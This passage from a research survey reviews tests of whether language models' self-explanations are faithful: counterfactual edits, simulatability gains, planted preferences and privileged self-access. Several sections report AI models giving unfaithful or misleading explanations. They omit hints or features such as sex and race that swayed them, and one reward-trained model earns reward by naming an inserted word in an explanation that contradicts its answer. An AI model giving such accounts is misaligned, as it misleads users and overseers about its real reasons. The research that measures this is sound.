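| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

φ = (15 × 56 − 15 × 14) / √(30 × 70 × 29 × 71) = 630 / 2,079 ≈ 0.30

The simple test uses only the first row, where this narrator scores 50%. A narrator that tossed a coin to decide whether to mention each edit would also score about 50%, but it would mention about 35 of the 70 unimportant edits too, so its phi would be about 0. A perfect narrator would mention all 30 decisive edits and none of the others, for a phi of 1. If a narrator mentions every edit, its mentions don't vary, so there is nothing to correlate and researchers count phi as 0.

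Phi also has a weakness, because it depends on how often edits are decisive. Random words rarely reverse a decision; in ComVE, they did so for Qwen2.5-72B in only 1.4% of cases. Suppose the same narrator still mentions half the decisive edits and a fifth of the others, but only 10 edits in 1,010 are decisive. It now mentions 5 of those 10 and 200 of the other 1,000, and phi falls from 0.30 to 0.07. The 200 unnecessary mentions count for more than the 5 omissions, so telling a model to be concise raises its score.

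Rare reversals can instead inflate scores on the simple test if researchers divide the failures by all edits rather than only the decisive ones. If 1.4% of edits reverse the decision, a narrator that never mentions a decisive edit would still score 98.6%. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which applies both kinds of test to models that handle images, warns of this and also reports the share of decisive edits that the model mentioned.

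Siegel and colleagues avoid the problem by asking a model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". At each length, they plot the share of decisive edits it mentions against the share of unimportant ones, then measure the area under the resulting curve. The area is 0.5 for a narrator that is equally likely to mention decisive and unimportant edits, and 1 for a perfect narrator. If the narrator in the example wrote at only one length, it would score 0.65, however rare the decisive edits were.

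They tested 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, using 20,000 edits for each of three tasks. Larger models within a family did better, and faithfulness rose with task accuracy on every measure. Parcalabescu and Frank had found no trend with size, but they used 100 cases per task and combined very different tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which measures how well an outside observer can predict a model, reports that larger models do better in some open families but finds no clear trend among proprietary models.

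The upward trend may not extend to the decisions where faithfulness matters most. On common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reason is probably one that people would find convincing, so stating it doesn't make the explanation less convincing. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model might still hide reasons people would disapprove of, such as an applicant's race, and that tests on ordinary tasks could then overestimate its faithfulness.

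### Training on the test

Human rationales can't teach a narrator to report what its own model relied on, as the example of the cardinal and the watermark shows. Counterfactual edits can provide a training target for this, because their results depend on the model.

Doi and colleagues trained the 7 and 13 billion parameter sizes of Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2 that follows instructions, to name the word in a text that most affected the model's answer, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early". They identified this word by blanking out one word at a time and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. They trained other versions to rewrite the text with that word blanked out, or to replace it with one that would reverse the answer. The tasks were judging the sentiment of social media posts, comparing sentence pairs and sorting news by topic.

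In a check from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), an explanation passed if making the change it described reversed the model's answer. In sentiment analysis, training raised the larger model's pass rate from 14% to 26% for naming the word, from 11% to 20% for blanking it out and from 30% to 60% for replacing it. Of the 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style, 15 improved and 3 got worse. Pass rates were low partly because removing one word often can't reverse an answer. For sentiment, even the words the researchers chose by measurement passed only 30 to 34% of the time.

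*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* had proposed judging such training by kinds of explanation the model did not practise, so that it can't succeed just by learning the format. The results were encouraging by that standard, since models trained only to name the important word also became better at blanking it out or replacing it. The skill was harder to carry over to new tasks, and did so consistently only for naming words. After training on sentiment, the larger model's pass rate rose by 7 percentage points for sentence pairs and by 4 for news.

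Doi and colleagues judge that the models kept their ability to do the tasks. But after the larger model learned to name words, its accuracy fell from 81% to 65% on sentence pairs and from 82% to 60% on news. A model that is less sure of its answers may change them more readily, so some of the higher pass rates could have come from that uncertainty rather than from better explanations.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to write whole sentences and used the counterfactual test as the reward. An explanation received 1 if it mentioned an edit that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The model wrote 16 explanations for each case, and training favoured those with higher rewards. Half of the edits in the data had changed the answer, so a model couldn't do well by always mentioning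 the edit or by always leaving it out.

One kind of edit added a random adjective or adverb. The other added a sentence such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", which always recommended a wrong answer. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, trained on e-SNLI and questions about social situations. The new tasks were ComVE and StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. The table gives the phi coefficients.

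| Edit | Model | Familiar tasks: before | After | New tasks: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | Llama | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Suggested answer | Qwen | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Random word | Llama | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Before training, the models' mentions of a suggestion were almost unrelated to whether it had swayed them. Training greatly strengthened this link, and the improvement carried over to new tasks for suggestions but hardly did for random words. Training on one kind of edit also did little for the other. The largest such gains came from training Llama on suggestions, which raised its score for random words from 0.05 to 0.18 on familiar tasks and from −0.07 to 0.11 on new ones.

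The difference may arise because suggestions offer a shortcut. Every suggestion was wrong, so a model that agrees with one has probably been swayed by it. A narrator could therefore get much of the reward by mentioning the teacher whenever its answer matches the teacher's. This would usually be accurate and useful to users, but anyone who read the question and the answer could do the same. The answer gives no similar clue about whether a random word influenced it.

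A narrative also earns the reward for mentioning the inserted word, regardless of whether the statement about the word is accurate. In one of Cheah and colleagues' examples, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the model must choose what he will want to do next. When the researchers inserted "tutorially" into the option "give directions in an organized fashion", the model switched its answer to making sure the directions were accurate. A trained model then explained that Remy would continue "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer but earns the full reward because it contains "tutorially".

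Cheah and colleagues checked for two cruder tricks. The trained models didn't copy more of the question when they correctly mentioned an edit, but they did write shorter explanations, especially when they left the edit out. The researchers recorded which edits changed an answer before training and did not repeat this afterward. If training alters the model's decisions, that record no longer describes the trained model, which writes the explanations. They did not measure how much the decisions changed.

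In a separate experiment, the models were trained to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit had changed their decision. They became much better at this on familiar tasks, but their written explanations still left out the influences they could now detect.

### Consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. A counterfactual test compares two outputs, the answer and the narrative, but faithfulness concerns the process that produced the answer. A model could use different parts of its network to answer and to explain while keeping the two consistent. They therefore call them self-consistency tests, and regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

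The tests disagree widely. On e-SNLI, Llama 2 7B passed between 1% and 65% of cases, depending on the test. Some disagreement is expected because the tests measure different things. One test inserts a mistake into a model's written reasoning and counts it as a failure if the answer stays the same, since the model evidently didn't need the reasoning. GPT-2 scored 0% on that test and 100% on the test with suggested answers because its answers didn't change in either. The 2024 paper by Siegel and colleagues separates the question of whether a narrative caused a decision from the question of whether it describes the decision correctly. A narrative written after the decision can't have caused it but may still describe it correctly.

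Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two lists by cosine similarity. It doesn't edit the input to create a new case. Suppose an application mentions a missed payment and a foreign surname. If these contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to the refusal and the same amounts to the explanation, the score is 1. If they contribute 0.2 and 0.8 to the explanation, the score falls to 0.47. On e-SNLI, the 11 models averaged between −0.11 and 0.18 when they explained after answering, so their answers and explanations mostly depended on different words.

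Parcalabescu and Frank describe this as a small step towards measuring faithfulness, but still call it a measure of consistency. It also doesn't take into account what the explanation claims. A model could get a high score if it relied heavily on the surname both when refusing the applicant and when writing "your surname played no part in this decision".

Siegel and colleagues replied that a counterfactual edit does reveal something about the process. If inserting a word changes the probabilities of the answers, the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context, and we can check whether the narrative reflects this. They add that tests that look inside a network can also be unreliable. One method used a model's activations to try to detect when it gave an answer it "knew" to be false, but later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. They suggest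 that reliable measurement may need both kinds of test.

The reply is partly convincing. An applicant who learns that her surname changed the decision has learned something true and important about the lender's model, even if nobody knows which part of the network was responsible. But a counterfactual test gives two narrators the same score if they mention the same edits, even when one narrative draws on the computation that produced the refusal and the other is a guess based on the application and the result.

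## Tests of whether a narrative lets an observer predict the system

Another way to tell an informative narrative from a guess is to test whether it helps someone predict the system's other decisions. Suppose the refused applicant reads, "Your two missed payments took off six points, and your income and your year at the address added back only three." She can then predict that the lender would approve a man with the same income and one year at his address but no missed payments. She couldn't predict this from "We considered your whole profile."

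A system is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. To test a narrative, researchers compare the observer's predictions with and without it. The observer has to predict the system's answer even when it is wrong, so a good narrative of a bad decision should lead the observer to expect similar bad decisions.

### Narratives that give away the answer

In the simplest version of the test, the observer predicts the same decision that the narrative explains. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that a high score may mean little, because the observer may be able to guess the decision from the input alone, or the narrative may give it away, as in "so the loan was too risky to approve". Using a T5 language model as the observer, they estimated that human explanations give away the answer about 85% of the time in a set of common-sense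 questions, and even more often in e-SNLI, in line with Camburu and colleagues' result. They don't consider giving away the answer a fault, but it has little to do with how informative the reason is.

For each case, they therefore check whether adding the explanation to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one (+1), a right one into a wrong one (−1), or neither (0). They then split the cases according to whether the observer could predict the answer from the explanation alone, and give the two groups equal weight:

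LAS = ½ × (average change where the explanation gives away the answer + average change where it doesn't)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations reveal the answer and raise the observer's accuracy from 90% to 100%. The other ten lower it from 70% to 50%. Overall accuracy rises from 88% to 95%, but the LAS is (10 − 20) / 2, or −5 points.

This correction made a large difference to one system that wrote its explanations without first settling on an answer. The observer predicted 94% of its e-SNLI answers correctly, but its LAS was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't give away the answer tended to mislead the observer. Human explanations scored 4.3 on e-SNLI and 14.7 on the common-sense questions. The best system, which drafted an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, scored 6.7 and 10.3.

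Three of the researchers also acted as the observer in 600 cases, and their scores for individual explanations correlated only moderately (0.29) with the T5 model's. When crowd workers rated the quality of the explanations, their ratings did not follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

### Predicting a related case

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether observers can use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answer to a different question. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In one example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. That explanation implies that pork belly is hard to find there too, but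 GPT-4 said it wasn't.

In one test, language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. People then judge what answer the explanation implies for each question and discard those for which it implies none. Precision is the share of the remaining questions that the model being explained answers as implied. Generality is higher when those questions are more varied.

On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, reasoning before answering had no clear advantage over explaining afterwards. GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned first and 84% when it explained afterwards, and GPT-3.5's scored 77% both ways. Precision was also almost unrelated to plausibility, with a correlation of 0.01, although the people who rated plausibility agreed with one another at 0.39. There is therefore no reason to expect that training a model to write explanations people like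 would help observers predict its answers.

A precision of 81% is hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well observers would have predicted the answers without the explanations. Some of their questions also depended on facts that the explanation left out. In one example, a model compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain why the hummingbird is heavier, and the related question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, an observer would have to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

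### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, combines related cases with a comparison against predictions made without the explanation:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. An observer, which is another language model, sees the question, the answer and a description of a second patient. It predicts what the first model will say about the second patient.
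3. The observer makes the prediction again with the explanation.
4. The researchers ask the first model about the second patient and check both predictions.

An observer that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so they divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

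If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.30. This means the observer makes 30% fewer mistakes. An NSG of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative one means they made the predictions worse.

The researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who leave their jobs, income, bank marketing and dilemmas for self-driving cars. In the first six, the two cases differ in at most two features. Both come from the dataset, which avoids the odd combinations that editing one feature at a time can produce, such as an executive on a very low salary. For the dilemmas, they generated pairs of crashes involving the same kinds of people.

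They tested 18 models from five families and averaged the results over five observers. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the share of explanations with which all five observers made the wrong prediction.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | All observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
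| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

On average, every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, with NSG ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Even with explanations, observers mispredicted almost one answer in five for the best models. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. But an ideal observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's usual answer to every question would reach an NSG of 77.8%, more than twice what its explanations achieved.

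Size mattered mainly among the smallest models. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose with every increase in size. In the Gemma 3 family, it jumped from 17.5% to 36.5% between the 1 and 4 billion parameter models and then levelled off. Claude Opus 4.5, the top model in its family, scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 33.8%.

The subject made a larger difference. Averaged over all the models, NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, all four Gemma models' explanations made the observers' predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

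### Explanations that misled every observer

One of the dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. A self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. GPT-5.2 explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving, and Claude cited a principle against actively harming people.

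The researchers then swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. An observer who believed either explanation would expect the car to continue, but both models chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, which suggests that sex influenced the choice and that the stated principle did not decide it. Each model answered each version only once, so the results may be partly due to chance.

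In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman earned more than $50,000 and gave her executive job as the main reason. It reversed its prediction for a black, divorced woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both features changed, the pair can't show which one mattered. Changing only race would give better evidence of discrimination. Across the income dataset, changes in race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common, but changes in education did. The researchers attribute most failures to difficulty explaining relevant features rather than to an attempt to hide bias.

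The shares in the last column of the table, about 6% to 15%, include cases where the observers would have been wrong anyway, so they don't measure how often an explanation caused the mistake. But a person who receives one of these explanations can't tell that it belongs to this group.

### Explanations written by another model

Perhaps any sensible explanation would help an observer, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the top three models in each family, the results were:

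| Family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations consistently helped observers predict them better than other models' explanations did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low pay and junior position. The second case described an employee with longer service, more education and the same pay. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other's.

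Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access, meaning that a model can report on itself better than another model given the same information could, though other researchers dispute this. The substitutes still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so most of the NSG came from information that another model could supply after seeing only the question and the answer. Similarly, in Nisbett and Wilson's study of the Updike novel, people who had never seen the passages could predict the readers' reports.

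An explanation can also help by correcting an observer's tendency to expect a model's answer to change too often. Without explanations, when a model gave the same answer to both cases, observers wrongly predicted a different one between 17% and 39% of the time, depending on the observer. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Some of the benefit may have come simply from making observers more confident that the first answer would hold.

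Better observers also gained less from explanations, which raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain unusual behaviour found in ordinary conversations. Their explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. An NSG therefore depends on both the explanation and the observer.

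The observers in these studies were language models, and people may use explanations differently. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested both people and language models on the same kind of task, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model observer can bypass the explanation.

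### What a correct prediction proves

A narrative can support good predictions without correctly describing how the system works. If every cardinal in a collection has both a red beak and the photographer's watermark, an observer who reads "it has a red beak" will correctly predict the output of a classifier that relies on the watermark. The mistake would show only in a photograph with the beak but no watermark. Related cases taken from an existing dataset are realistic, but they can leave out the unusual combinations that would expose a false reason.

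A narrative can correctly predict the effect of an edit without describing the mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The model usually said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b". "The names misled the model" is therefore a useful explanation of the error, and it has passed a test that it could have failed. It doesn't identify the part of the network that connected the names to the wrong range, and Karvonen and colleagues explicitly don't require an explanation to do so.

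A true description can be too complicated to help an observer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a complete list of a model's weights, which describes its computation perfectly but would be useless to a human. A shorter text can also be more useful than a fuller one. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues compared the explanations written for users with the reasoning the models had produced before answering. The explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722, but the explanations gave the higher NSG.

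Karvonen and colleagues found something similar when they let an observer consult tools that describe a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders with labelled features. None of the three tools improved the observer's predictions over reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the researchers would edit and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. One tool's descriptions stated a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. An observer given a list of accurately named concepts may therefore still have to guess which of them affected the behaviour.

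### Why the hint experiments can also be right

Mayne and colleagues' positive result and the experiments in which models followed a planted hint without mentioning it can both be true of the same narrator. Suppose a lender's model relies mostly on income and missed payments but also marks down applicants with foreign surnames. Its narratives describe the financial reasons accurately but never mention surnames. Over 100 pairs of applicants, they raise an observer's correct predictions from 70 to 79, for an NSG of 0.30. The surname accounts for 5 of the 21 remaining mistakes.

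A researcher who suspects discrimination looks only at cases where changing the surname reversed the decision. The narratives never mention the surname in these cases, so they score 0% on this second test. The first test measures how much information the narratives give on average across many ordinary differences between applicants, while the second measures how often they omit one influence the researcher has chosen.

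Mayne and colleagues describe the hint test as a version of their own test in which the only related case is the same question with the hint added. They prefer a wider range of cases, partly because newer models increasingly resist hints, which leaves fewer failures to find. That is a good reason to want another measure, but a model that ignores hints about exam questions may still fail to report other influences. They acknowledge that NSG is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also don't know whether explanations that are informative in ordinary tasks remain so when a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

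Progress on one test may not carry over to the other. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trained models to write reasoning that helps an observer predict them. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints, but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

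## Tests with planted preferences

To find out whether a narrator leaves out an influence, a researcher has to know what the influences are, and nobody has a complete list for a working model. One solution is to plant the influences by training a model to choose by weights that the researchers drew at random. They then know roughly what a correct account of the model's choices would contain, and they can ask the model for one.

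### A hundred invented shoppers

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini:

1. They invented 100 agents, each with one type of decision. Macbeth always chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators.
2. They gave each type of decision five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos, and drew a random weight from −100 to +100 for each.
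3. They worked out which option each agent would prefer in 50 choices, 5,000 in all, and trained the models on the results. The weights never appeared in the training data.
4. They asked the trained models for 50 new choices per agent, and estimated from these the weights that the models were using.
5. In separate conversations, they showed the models ten more pairs of options per agent. The models had to report how heavily they weighted each attribute without stating a choice. The researchers averaged the ten reports.

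An agent scores an option by multiplying each attribute's value, scaled by the attribute's range, by its weight and adding the results. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −40 for walkability. If one condo exceeds another by half the range on both attributes and the two are equal on the other three, the first scores 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.5 = 20 points more, so Macbeth chooses it.

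The fourth step uses logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict a set of choices:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅))

Here d is the difference between options A and B on one attribute, as a share of that attribute's range, and w is the weight to estimate. The researchers estimated the weights because a model may not learn the planted ones exactly. The estimated weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had mostly learned the planted weights. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the estimated ones.

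| Weights reported by | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, about the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Model trained on the choices, about unplanted preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Same model after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, so a single reported weight could easily be wrong. At 0.75, they account for 56%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people on a comparable task is about 0.80, much better than one would expect from Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

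To train the models to report accurately, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. This kept the models from improving by memorising the answers. The last two rows cover 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, whose choices were never part of the training. The models had to report the preferences they already attributed to these characters.

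### What the controls exclude

Common sense is little help in guessing planted weights, because Macbeth is as likely to be assigned a preference for low ceilings as for high ones. But the training did not completely replace the models' earlier preferences, so guesses about what most people like could still have matched what remained. The untrained models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights the trained models used, however, so such guesses explain little of the 0.54 and 0.50.

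The models also couldn't infer the weights from visible choices, as any other reader could, since they chose and reported in separate conversations.

Common sense is harder to rule out as the source of accurate reports when the preferences were not planted. A model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean probably relies partly on what people generally want, and the same knowledge would let it describe the choice fairly accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models. Before any training on choices, all but the smallest reported their preferences better than chance, and the researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. The rise from 0.46 to 0.71 could therefore mean that GPT-4o learned to report its own preferences, or that it became better at turning common sense into numbers.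 Plunkett and colleagues did not test how well another model could have guessed the same weights.

### Reciting a stored fact

Training on Macbeth's choices changed how GPT-4o compares condos, but it may also have stored "Macbeth likes high ceilings" as a fact, much like "Macbeth is a Scottish nobleman". When someone asks how much weight Macbeth gives each feature, the model could repeat this fact without using the process that compares the condos. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out.

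The recited report would be accurate as long as the fact matched the process. But if later training changed the model's choices but not the fact, the model would report a preference it no longer had. One can test for this by changing a model's behaviour and checking whether its reports change accordingly.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from a different task. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed from the prompt. The training answers came from the model's original behaviour, but training shifted that behaviour slightly. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations fitted the new behaviour in 79% of cases for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories, and 63% for refusals of requests. A model that only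 repeated its training answers would have described the old behaviour. The explanations fitted the new behaviour better only when training also penalised the model for moving away from its original answers. Without the penalty, the explanations became outdated, fitting the old behaviour better.

Atkinson and colleagues looked for the cause of the reports inside the network. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on the choices alone and compared two versions saved during training. In the early version, the choices already matched the planted weights at 0.82, but the reports matched the choices at only about 0.25. In the later version, the choices matched the weights at 0.92 and the reports matched the choices at 0.83. The model evidently learned to choose by the planted weights before it could accurately report how it chose, so learning the choices does not automatically produce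 accurate reports.

They then removed the trained changes one layer at a time and found that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. They suggest that this earlier position lets the model's existing machinery for putting things into words use the preferences. A second experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on all 40 layers could not report its preferences accurately, but it did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

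Finally, they taught copies of the early and late versions one new character each, and kept 32 pairs in which both copies chose well but only the late one reported accurately. For each copy, they estimated how much each part of the new training contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two sets of estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the others.

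This is good evidence that a report can draw on the same stored preference as the choice. If it does, reciting that preference gives the real reason, whether or not we call it a fact. But a similarity of 0.34 still leaves a large difference between the two tasks. All the accurate reporters in this comparison were also built on the version with more training, which may have contributed to the difference between the groups.

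### Knowing oneself better than an outsider

An accurate report may still contain only what an outsider could have worked out. Researchers disagree about whether models have the privileged access that Mayne and colleagues credited them with, partly because researchers compare the models with different outsiders.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used a demanding comparison in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to answer questions about what it would do, such as what the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" would be. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly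 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, general ability can't explain the advantage.

They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

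Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, by working out internally what it would answer and then picking out the second character. That would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story. Such self-knowledge is limited, since a model can work out that it would answer "Fuji" without knowing why. Predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer is closer to giving a reason, and Llama lost its advantage on that task, with 74.5% accuracy against GPT-4o's 76.5%.

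In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) asked models about tendencies instead of single answers. According to Plunkett and colleagues, they trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour, and the models could then describe the tendency they had acquired. Models trained to write insecure code also described their code as insecure. Plunkett and colleagues adapted this method by replacing the broad tendency with five numbers.

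Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, doubt both results. The text that models learn from may already link insecure code with statements about dangerous code, so training a model on one could make it produce the other. In self-prediction tests, the second model may predict the first poorly just because the two differ in many ways. A fairer comparison would use a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. This objection applies less to the experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed, because that experiment compares a model's predictions with its own earlier behaviour.

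Song and colleagues asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave each sentence. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The answers did not, and a second test on predicting words gave the same result. But these models had no training in self-report, while Binder's were trained on 30,000 examples, so both findings may be right.

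Betley's result may also have a simpler explanation. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that light training can act much like adding one fixed vector to a model's activations. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single vector could reproduce trained behaviours, including writing insecure code. A vector that pushes a model towards "risky" could affect both which gamble it picks and which word it uses to describe itself. The self-description would be true and have the same cause as the choice, even though the model had examined nothing. A single fixed vector is a less plausible explanation of Plunkett's result, because each of the 100 agents had different weights.

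In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), the outsider is any method that uses no more computation than the model's own report. A model introspects only if its report is more reliable than any such method. The paper compares a weaker standard to the case of a patient who is shown a thermometer reading taken while she slept. If she then says she has a fever, her answer is correct and has the right cause, but anyone who saw the thermometer could have given it.

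The experiments in that paper concern sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. Four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it. Temperature may be unusually hard to report, because software normally applies it after the network computes the word probabilities. The failure is therefore weak evidence about preferences that the network itself contains.

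Whether the models have privileged access to their planted weights depends on which outsider they are compared with. Someone who sees only the reporting prompt can't guess the weights, so the models have privileged access by that comparison. Binder and colleagues' outsider also gets the training data, and a capable model could probably infer Macbeth's weights from his 50 choices. An outsider allowed the same amount of computation could ask for ten choices instead of ten reports, and estimate the weights from those choices. Plunkett and colleagues did not compare the models with either of these last two outsiders.

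Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict their own behavior better than other models do and attributes this to privileged access to their own learned concepts, but it finds no evidence in these results that models are aware of how they process information. It also cites a test in which models did only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two equally applicable rules they would follow. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

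### The reality check

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set two conditions for an experiment to establish introspection. The first is privileged access, which they define as a report that depends on internal states beyond what the input alone would reveal. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation of the model's own processing. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule may be reliable, but it does not represent the alteration as something that happened to the model.

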